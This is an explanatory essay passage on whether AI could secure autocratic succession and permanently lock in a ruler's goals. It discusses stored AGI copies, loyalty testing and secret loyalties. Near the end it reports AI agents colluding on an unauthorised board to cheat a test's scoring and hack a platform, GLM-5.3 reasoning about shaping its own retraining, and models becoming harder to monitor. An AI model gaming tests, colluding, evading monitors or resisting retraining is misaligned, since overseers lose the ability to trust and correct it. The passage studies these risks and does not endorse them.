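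Digital storage could keep this record almost free of errors. The simplest method is to store several copies and use the majority value for each bit. If each copy independently has a 1 percent chance of getting a given bit wrong, a majority of three copies is wrong about 0.03 percent of the time, and a majority of five about 0.001 percent. Errors can also build up during long calculations. One remedy is to repeat each part on different hardware and pass on the most common result. For a calculation of w steps, the total work then grows in proportion to w log w instead of w, which is practical even when w is huge.

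Majority voting works only if the errors are independent, and a meteor that hits a computer destroys every copy inside it. The ruler's institution would therefore spread its data, its AI systems and the resources it needs for recovery across many places on Earth. Only a worldwide catastrophe or deliberate action could then destroy them all.

The AI systems must also reliably pursue the recorded goals. Building systems that pursue their intended goals is called the alignment problem, and it remains unsolved. But Finnveden and colleagues argue that lock-in requires only a relatively easy version of it, because human-level systems would be enough and a dominant power could use slow, expensive methods while stopping anyone else from using less careful ones. The match with the ruler's goals would not need to be perfect either. For example, if each human successor had a 90 percent chance of keeping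 the ruler's main goal, the chance of it surviving ten successions would be about 35 percent. A single handover to an AI system with a 70 percent chance of having the right goal would be more likely to preserve that goal, provided the system never changed.

The AI system might change, however, even if its hardware never made an error, because a system that acts in the world has to keep learning, and what it learns may alter what it wants. Finnveden and colleagues' main safeguard is to keep the original system in storage. When a decision is important or unfamiliar, the institution starts a fresh copy of the original, tells it only what it needs to know, and asks it what to do. Because the briefing could sway the answer, the institution can brief several copies differently and let them debate. It can also reset the systems that do routine work, have other systems supervise them, and use majority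 votes to cancel out random changes. If some line of thought still leads the systems astray, a cautious institution can forbid it. At the extreme, it could halt philosophy or technological progress.

Finnveden and colleagues are confident that goals can be stored and that an institution that already has uncontested military and economic power can be defended. They are less certain about alignment and drift, and say that they cannot identify and exclude every possible source of drift. Overall, they think it more likely than not that an institution could eliminate nearly all internal drift if it wanted to, but they say little about whether anyone will do so.

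In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill restates the argument as a plan for a dominant power that wants to fix a constitution permanently. The power trains an AGI to understand the constitution and to aim to enforce it. It then either lets the AGI run the country or builds all military and police AI to obey the constitution. It stores copies of the AGI in several places and reloads the original from time to time to check that the working systems have kept to their goals. MacAskill compares this last step to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution. He thinks a single country could do the same within its own borders, though the result would last indefinitely only if that country came to dominate the world or could hold on to its share of power.

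If the AGI itself rules, all three parts of the succession problem disappear. There is no heir to grow impatient, the elite have no successor to choose, and the goals stay fixed. If people still hold office, the AGI would need to enforce an order of succession as well as a doctrine. It could enforce primogeniture, for example, more reliably than any medieval law did. In Zhou's model, protection this strong would secure the throne even for a weak heir. The ruler could then choose an heir too weak to threaten him without leaving that heir vulnerable to the elite, which would remove the dilemma Li and colleagues describe.

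Finnveden and colleagues also suggest that AI could solve commitment problems, like the one Egorov and Sonin see in succession, because people who disagree could build a system to enforce a compromise. An AGI in command of the army could have held Juan Carlos to his promise to Franco, and Tokayev to his arrangement with Nazarbayev. Such an AGI would preserve the ruler's goals, but not necessarily his regime. If it needed no human supporters, it would have no reason to keep the old elite in place unless its instructions required it.

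MacAskill also imagines that Stalin, in the 1950s, could have uploaded his mind or trained an AGI to imitate his personality closely. He could then have filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. MacAskill thinks that such a regime could last indefinitely if outsiders did not interfere. But Finnveden and colleagues argue that copies of the same person may come into conflict, because people want some things for themselves, such as their own happiness. If every copy of Stalin wanted to be the one in charge, the Politburo would be full of rivals. AI systems designed to serve Stalin's goals, with no ambitions of their own, would be safer for him than copies.

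### A ruler who does not die

Some rulers have tried to put off the succession by living longer. Stephen Clare's *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, a 2024 profile for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, gives several examples. Chinese emperors took elixirs of immortality, some of which probably contained lead. Kim Il-Sung, the founder of North Korea, received blood transfusions from young people. Nazarbayev spent millions in state funds on research that reportedly produced only a yogurt drink. AGI might speed up medical research enough to end ageing. Alternatively, a ruler might continue as a digital copy, with spare copies in case of accident or assassination.

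If the ruler never dies, the elite never have to agree on a successor, though policy can still change if he changes his mind. MacAskill expects that people may one day be able to alter their own minds to prevent such changes. A religious zealot, for example, might choose to make his faith unshakeable.

A longer life does not protect a ruler from overthrow, and may make it more likely, because an heir or ambitious subordinate could no longer expect to gain power by waiting for the ruler to die. Nazarbayev lost power while he was still alive, so better results from longevity research would not have helped him keep it.

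Finnveden and colleagues cite Sandberg's estimate that ending ageing would add only about four years to the average reign, and contrast it with Caplan's view that succession matters a great deal. But if AI greatly reduced the risk of overthrow, ageing would matter much more.

If all hazards are constant, mean tenure is 1 divided by the sum of the hazards that apply. Sandberg's mean tenures of 12 years with ageing and 16 without it therefore imply total hazards of 0.0833 and 0.0625 a year. The 0.0625 can be treated as the hazard of overthrow and the remaining 0.0208 as the hazard of death.

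| Hazard of overthrow | Mean tenure with death | Mean tenure without death | Years gained by ending death |
|---|---|---|---|
| As now (0.0625) | 12 | 16 | 4 |
| Halved (0.03125) | 19 | 32 | 13 |
| Cut tenfold (0.00625) | 37 | 160 | 123 |
| Cut a hundredfold (0.000625) | 47 | 1,600 | 1,553 |

Loyal guards and a longer life extend a ruler's time in power far more together than separately. Ending death alone adds about 4 years to the mean reign, but it adds about 123 if the hazard of overthrow is first cut tenfold. If rulers still die, even perfect protection from overthrow could not raise the mean above 48 years.

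The tenfold cut is an assumption, and no evidence yet shows how much AI would reduce the hazard. The cut would also have to apply to every way of losing power other than death, including foreign invasion, which guards who prevent palace coups may do little to stop. Assuming a constant hazard of death, on the other hand, could make the estimated gain of 123 years from ending death too low. Real rulers become more likely to die as they age, so few would reach the longer tenures that raise the mean to 37 years.

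Even a mean of 160 years before overthrow is far from permanent rule, since a ruler facing that hazard has only about a 0.2 percent chance of lasting 1,000 years. For a 50 percent chance of lasting that long, the hazard would have to fall to roughly 0.0007 a year, about a ninth of that level.

### How likely the proponents think it is

Most people who take this possibility seriously think it unlikely. 80,000 Hours puts the chance of stable totalitarianism, a totalitarian regime that lasts for centuries or millennia, at below 1 percent over roughly the next century. Clare reaches this estimate, about 0.3 percent, by multiplying three guesses: a 25 percent chance that technology will make such entrenchment possible, a 25 percent chance that some leader or group will then try it, and a 5 percent chance that the attempt will succeed. The 5 percent figure is low partly because Clare expects the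 rest of the world to resist.

These numbers are rough, as Clare acknowledges. David Althaus, who has written on the risks from malevolent leaders, reported that the article put the chance of a totalitarian regime controlling the world indefinitely at about 1 in 30,000, roughly a hundredth of the present figure. Althaus thought it considerably more likely that such a regime would control a significant part of humanity's future, but he had not studied the question closely. The profile is also not independent support for the idea that AI could solve succession. Clare, MacAskill, and Davidson and colleagues all rely on *AGI and Lock-in* for the claim that AI could preserve a ruler's goals indefinitely, so the weaknesses of that paper also affect their arguments.

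Caplan gave a 5 percent chance that a totalitarian world government will arise within the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand. Spread evenly over ten centuries, this is about 0.5 percent per century, close to Clare's figure. But Clare also counts a regime that entrenches itself in one large country.

Caplan's estimate depends heavily on whether independent states survive. He puts the chance at 0.1 percent if their number does not fall over the thousand years, and at 25 percent if only one country is left. He considered cheap genetic screening for personality traits, not AI, and it changed his estimate much less. With screening available, he put the chance at 3 percent if people kept their reproductive freedom and 10 percent under extensive government regulation. On Caplan's numbers, then, a technology that helps a ruler control who succeeds him is much less dangerous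 while rival states remain.

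## Whether AI loyalty would hold and could be inherited

An autocrat who replaces his guards and officials with loyal machines must still decide whom they will obey after his death. He could have them obey a named heir, obey whoever holds his office, or keep serving his own goals. No study has compared these designs, so the comparison below is based on the older models of succession and has not been tested.

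### Whom the machines obey next

If the machines switch to a named heir when the ruler dies, the heir again gains from the death, and perhaps more safely than before. In a coup against a human regime, the plotter must remove the ruler and then get officers and officials to accept him as the replacement. Suppose the 55-year-old brother in the earlier example has a 40 percent chance of killing the ruler and, if he does, a 50 percent chance of winning acceptance. His overall chance of success, p, is 0.2, which is below the 0.25 at which he strikes, so he waits. An automatic transfer makes acceptance certain, which raises p to 0.4, and he strikes. To deter him again, AI guards would have to bring his chance of killing the ruler below 25 percent. Very good guards might manage that, but they would have to watch for poison and neglected illness as well as armed attack.

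The heir may also need some real control before the ruler dies. If the ruler has a stroke or develops dementia, machines that accept only his orders will have no competent commander. He could let the heir take over once doctors certify that he is unfit, but then a plotter would only have to win over the doctors. He could instead share command in advance, but that raises p directly. With the ruler at 60, even the son strikes if p exceeds 0.67, though this limit rises as the ruler ages.

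| Ruler's age | Son strikes if p exceeds | Brother strikes if p exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.67 | 0.25 |
| 65 | 0.75 | 0.33 |
| 70 | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| 74 | 0.97 | 0.83 |

A ruler could therefore hand over control in stages and stay below the limit. Machines would help because he could set an heir's permissions exactly, whereas he cannot control how fast an heir's human following grows. But the schedule works only if the ruler knows roughly when he will die. Suppose he is 74 and has given his son enough control to have a 0.9 chance of winning a coup. The son waits because his father has only a year to live. If a new treatment then gives the father ten more years, the limit falls to about 0.65, or 0.73 if the son gains ten years too, and the son attempts a coup.

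Machines that obey whoever holds the ruler's office would give the elite an obvious leader, as long as everyone knows who holds it. Contenders would then fight over the office and whatever determines whom the machines recognise as its holder, such as a court ruling, a vote in parliament or a digital key. In Uzbekistan, machines bound to the written succession rule would have obeyed the chairman of the Senate instead of the prime minister, whom the elite preferred. Human soldiers can split or stay neutral when two people claim power, but machines would all follow the same claimant. That might prevent a civil war, but it would leave the loser defenceless, so contenders would fight harder for the office.

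Making AI loyal to an office also endangers the living ruler, because the AI would protect whoever holds the office. In Kazakhstan, an army of machines loyal to the presidency would have switched its obedience from Nazarbayev to Tokayev on the day of the handover. Such loyalty would not prevent policy drift either.

If the machines go on serving the ruler's own goals, no human inherits, so no heir has a reason to kill him. Something must still decide what those goals require. Finnveden and colleagues compare two arrangements. In one, each supervising system holds its own understanding of the goals and checks other systems against it. In the other, a central interpreter rules on what the goals mean, and the supervisors check only that other systems intend to follow its rulings. Finnveden and colleagues lean towards the central interpreter for complex goals, because it can spend more effort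 on hard cases and because separate interpretations might diverge and lead to conflict. They acknowledge that it creates a single point of failure, and suggest using several interpreters that settle their disagreements before anyone acts on a ruling.

In such a regime, people who wanted power would try to control the information the interpreter receives. Finnveden and colleagues note that a selective summary can easily make a good decision sound terrible. An interpreter that starts fresh from storage should therefore be slow to condemn systems that have more information, but this caution makes gradual drift harder to stop. The ruler's goals may also conflict. If he wants both his doctrine and his family to stay in power and his granddaughter rejects the doctrine, the interpreter must sacrifice one of them, possibly without instructions from him about which.

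The ruler also has to decide how long he can keep revising the goals he gives his machines. If he can change them on his deathbed, so can anyone able to coerce or impersonate him. If he fixes them early, the machines may resist him when he changes his mind.

### Guards that refuse a murderer

AI guards might deter an heir from murdering the ruler by refusing to obey him if he did, much as many legal systems stop a killer from inheriting from the victim. Suppose the guards would correctly identify the brother as the killer half the time. His 40 percent chance of killing the ruler would then give him only a 20 percent chance of ruling, so he would wait. But the guards must also avoid blaming the innocent. If they wrongly refused more than one innocent heir in five, waiting would be worth less than 4 years of rule to the brother, while a coup would still be worth 4, so he would attempt one.

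The guards would have to tell a murder from an old man's natural death, even if the heir's allies ran the hospital. They would also need somebody else to obey if they refused the heir, and that person would have a motive to kill the ruler and frame the heir. They would have to follow the dead ruler's instructions against the wishes of everyone alive, and the heir must have had no chance to alter those instructions beforehand. They would need to do this only until they had determined who killed the ruler, which demands far less than preserving his goals for centuries.

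### Keeping loyalty and checking it

All these designs need machines that stay loyal, and a way to check that they have. Finnveden and colleagues think AI goals could be more stable than human ones. People's goals change with hunger, age, social pressure and new arguments, probably because such changes were useful to our ancestors. Developers who understood how training forms an AI system's goals could reduce or remove these causes. But a system's goals may be spread across habits of thought that it has to update as it learns, as human values seem to be, so learning could change the goals too. Goals also depend on concepts, whose meanings can shift. A system that protects "the nation", for example, may gradually come to count different people as part of it.

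To check loyalty, Finnveden and colleagues would place a system in simulated situations, especially crises in which it would play a pivotal role. A disloyal system might behave well whenever it suspected a test, but testers at least as capable as the system should notice and remove any clue that would give the test away. They cannot simulate every situation, however. If they cannot factor a very large number, for instance, they cannot show the system its factors. The system could recognise the correct factors if it ever saw them, and could be disloyal only then.

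One remedy is to supervise a system closely whenever something so unprecedented appears. Another is to read its internal computations for warning signs, such as an attempt to work out whether it is being watched. Finnveden and colleagues think it more likely than not that an institution willing to make large sacrifices could eventually build AGI that is transparent enough for this. That leaves considerable doubt about a method that a ruler's life would depend on.

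The ruler must rely on other people or systems to do this checking. Davidson and colleagues warn of secret loyalties, in which a system appears to serve its owner or the law but covertly serves someone else. If such systems help to design the next generation, they can pass the loyalty on. An heir in charge of the ruler's AI programme would be well placed to create such a loyalty to himself. He would then not need the visible following that alarms the ruler in the older models, so p could rise close to 1 without the ruler noticing.

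To counter these dangers, Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers train AI systems to follow the law and to refuse to help anyone insert a hidden loyalty. They also recommend audits of models, training data and code, security measures strong enough to stop a company's own senior executives, and that governments buy military systems from more than one supplier. They accept that a powerful leader could remove many of these safeguards, but they think no one person could remove some of them, such as technically enforced terms of service. An autocrat would want audits for secret loyalties, which protect him, but not AI systems with a duty to follow the law, which would limit him. The audits also carry a risk, because people with enough access to find a hidden loyalty may have enough to plant one.

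The economist Robin Hanson (2022), in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, doubts that lasting institutions keep their values. Firms, cities and nations can survive indefinitely, but what they value often changes. Hanson notes that software also "consistently rots", even though it does not age. He also doubts that an AGI's values would be in a separate module that learning does not change. He thinks the only scenario that comes close to producing permanent control is a single AI very rapidly becoming more capable than all of humanity, and he is sceptical that this will happen.

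Finnveden and colleagues designed the resets and supervision to work even if individual systems drift, so their case does not rest on immortality alone, or on a separate module for values. But the comparison with software points to a serious problem for a regime that has rivals. Software rots largely because the world around it changes. A dominant power could avoid this by halting technological progress, but an ordinary autocracy that did so would fall behind its neighbours. An ordinary autocracy therefore has to keep replacing its systems, and each replacement is another chance for their goals to change or for someone to change them.

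### Loyalty without fear

Autocrats also control people through fear, and this may not work on machines. In *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025), the legal scholar Scott Veitch argues that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run. These states can imprison a disloyal officer or frighten him into confessing, but they cannot do either to an AI agent, which may also be able to copy itself or move abroad. Veitch adds that AI agents lack the positive feelings that a party relies on in its members, such as honour and devotion to a cause, and that "machine loyalty" is only a simulation.

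A ruler needs his guards to obey, whatever they feel, and obedience that comes from training does not depend on fear. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that AI's lack of human motives may even help. People often need a belief, such as a religious doctrine that justifies a king's rule, to reconcile obedience with their other values, whereas an AI system could have the ruler's aim as its own. Fear can also turn people against a ruler, as when an heir in Zhou's model strikes because he expects to lose his place. An AI system would not share that motive unless its goals gave it some other reason to avoid removal.

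Veitch's objection is stronger where training has failed. A general who has lost faith in the ruler may still obey because he fears for his family. The ruler has no such hold over a disloyal machine. He can retrain it or shut it down, but only if he notices the problem in time and the machine does not stop him. Veitch also predicts that advanced AI will be impossible to align with a regime's values. He offers little argument for this, and it is the main point in dispute.

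The historian Yuval Noah Harari worries instead that the ruler will come to depend on AI. In Spotmedia's interview *AI is not all good news for dictators*, he argues that dictatorships are far more vulnerable than democracies to a takeover by algorithms, because an AI system might need to manipulate only one person. A system that learned to manipulate a US president might still face opposition from Congress, the courts, state governors and the media.

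Replacing the elite with machines would make this worse, because a ruler without officials has fewer independent sources of information. He could end up with the title of ruler but little of the power, as may have happened to Mojtaba Khamenei. This could happen even if the machines were loyal. If all the ruler's reports come from copies of one system, they may contain the same mistake, and he will have no one to point it out. Buying systems from several suppliers would reduce this danger, but he would then have to decide which to believe when they disagreed.

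### What AI systems did in 2026

Safeguards in which copies of an AI system outvote or supervise one another work best if the copies do not all fail together. In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI spent several days hacking Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated with the research group Redwood Research. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined how the agents used an unauthorised message board to coordinate the attack. In a summary with the same title, Ryan Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, reports that about 1,200 agents in separate computing environments used the board to help one another cheat on a test, and that about 700 joined the attack. Some ended their own attempts at the test to gather information for the others.

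Any plan that relies on majority votes among copies of an AI is vulnerable to errors the copies share. If all copies are wrong together in one case in 500, the majority will be wrong at least 0.2 percent of the time, however many copies vote. Copies that can communicate might also persuade one another to break a rule.

The agents were not rebelling against their owner, however. They most often joined the attack to learn how the test's automatic scoring worked so they could trick it, and Greenblatt found that they rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. The investigation did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, and a single incident cannot show how often agents would cooperate this way. A state could separate its machines more strictly, but soldiers and officials that cannot communicate would be much less useful.

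An heir to an AI apparatus may want to retrain it to serve new goals, and evidence from one language model bears on whether he could. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 occasionally reasoned, without prompting, about how its actions might affect later training and so shape future models. The model appeared to believe that the goals it was protecting were the ones its developers intended. Højmark and Newman, who work at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, think this reasoning probably grew out of earlier reasoning about tests and rewards during training.

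They warn that a model with bad goals could use similar reasoning to fake good behaviour during training and keep its goals. Such resistance might help a dead ruler, since his machines could pretend to accept an heir's changes and go on serving him. But the same machines could resist the ruler himself if he tried to correct a mistake while alive. The examples show that GLM-5.3, a current model, can reason about its own retraining, even though nobody designed it to protect a ruler's wishes. They do not show that it has resisted retraining, and an heir with full control of a system's hardware could replace the system with another.

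Checking an AI system's loyalty also depends on seeing what it is doing. Companies already use one AI system to monitor another by reading its actions and written reasoning, a simple form of the supervision Finnveden and colleagues propose. In tests of new models for the UK government's AI Security Institute, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tracked the properties that make this monitoring possible (*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, 2026). Many of these properties are weakening, some faster than the researchers expected. The institute's account, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), states that alignment is not solved and that developers cannot yet guarantee their systems will always behave as intended.

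Jordan Taylor, the paper's first author, is more reassuring about current oversight in an informal post that gives only his own views. He thinks AI systems that deliberately misbehave can usually be caught, and that researchers can usually find hidden goals that a system is aware of having. He warns that this may become harder as AI grows more capable. His view suggests that a ruler could detect many secret loyalties today, but today's systems cannot yet replace the ruler's elite. By the time they can, the checks may be less reliable. That decline is not inevitable, though, and a state that cared more about control than performance could choose systems that are easier to monitor.

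### What governments have deployed

Governments already use AI for surveillance, policing and military targeting, but these systems work alongside the people a ruler depends on. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compared six systems in the United States, the United Kingdom, the Netherlands, Israel, China and Russia. It found that features such as weak oversight and the use of administrative data for policing enable authoritarian practices in democracies as well as autocracies. These practices did not require highly capable AI.

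Surveillance systems in Moscow and Xinjiang show what such technology can do for an autocratic regime. Moscow introduced Sfera, a facial recognition system, as a way to pay for metro journeys. By 2022, its use had led to the detention of 141 residents for taking part in protests, and many former protesters reported that police arrested them ahead of major holidays, before any new protest had begun. In Xinjiang, the Integrated Joint Operations Platform combines biometric, medical, location and communications data on the Uyghur population with officials' reports on residents' religious practices. Its surveillance is advanced, but investigators found that it selects people for detention using simple rules.

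In both places, cameras and databases do work that once required many informers, but police officers still make the arrests. A system can also leave people in place while reducing the judgment they exercise. The Israeli military has said that analysts check the targets that its Lavender system recommends in Gaza. Investigative reports cited by Sania and colleagues found that analysts spent only about 20 seconds on each target, confirming that it was male, though they could still have refused. Amsterdam's city officials did stop one of the six systems, SlimmeCheck, which looked for welfare fraud. They dismantled it after audits found bias.

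Sania and colleagues chose systems with enough public documentation in English, so the study would probably miss a secret system that a ruler used to watch his own ministers. The systems it covers mostly help a state control its population, whereas insiders were behind most of the irregular exits that Svolik counted. Surveillance of the elite might reduce the danger from insiders, but the ruler would need someone to run it. That person would know more about the elite than anyone else and could use the knowledge to organise a coup.
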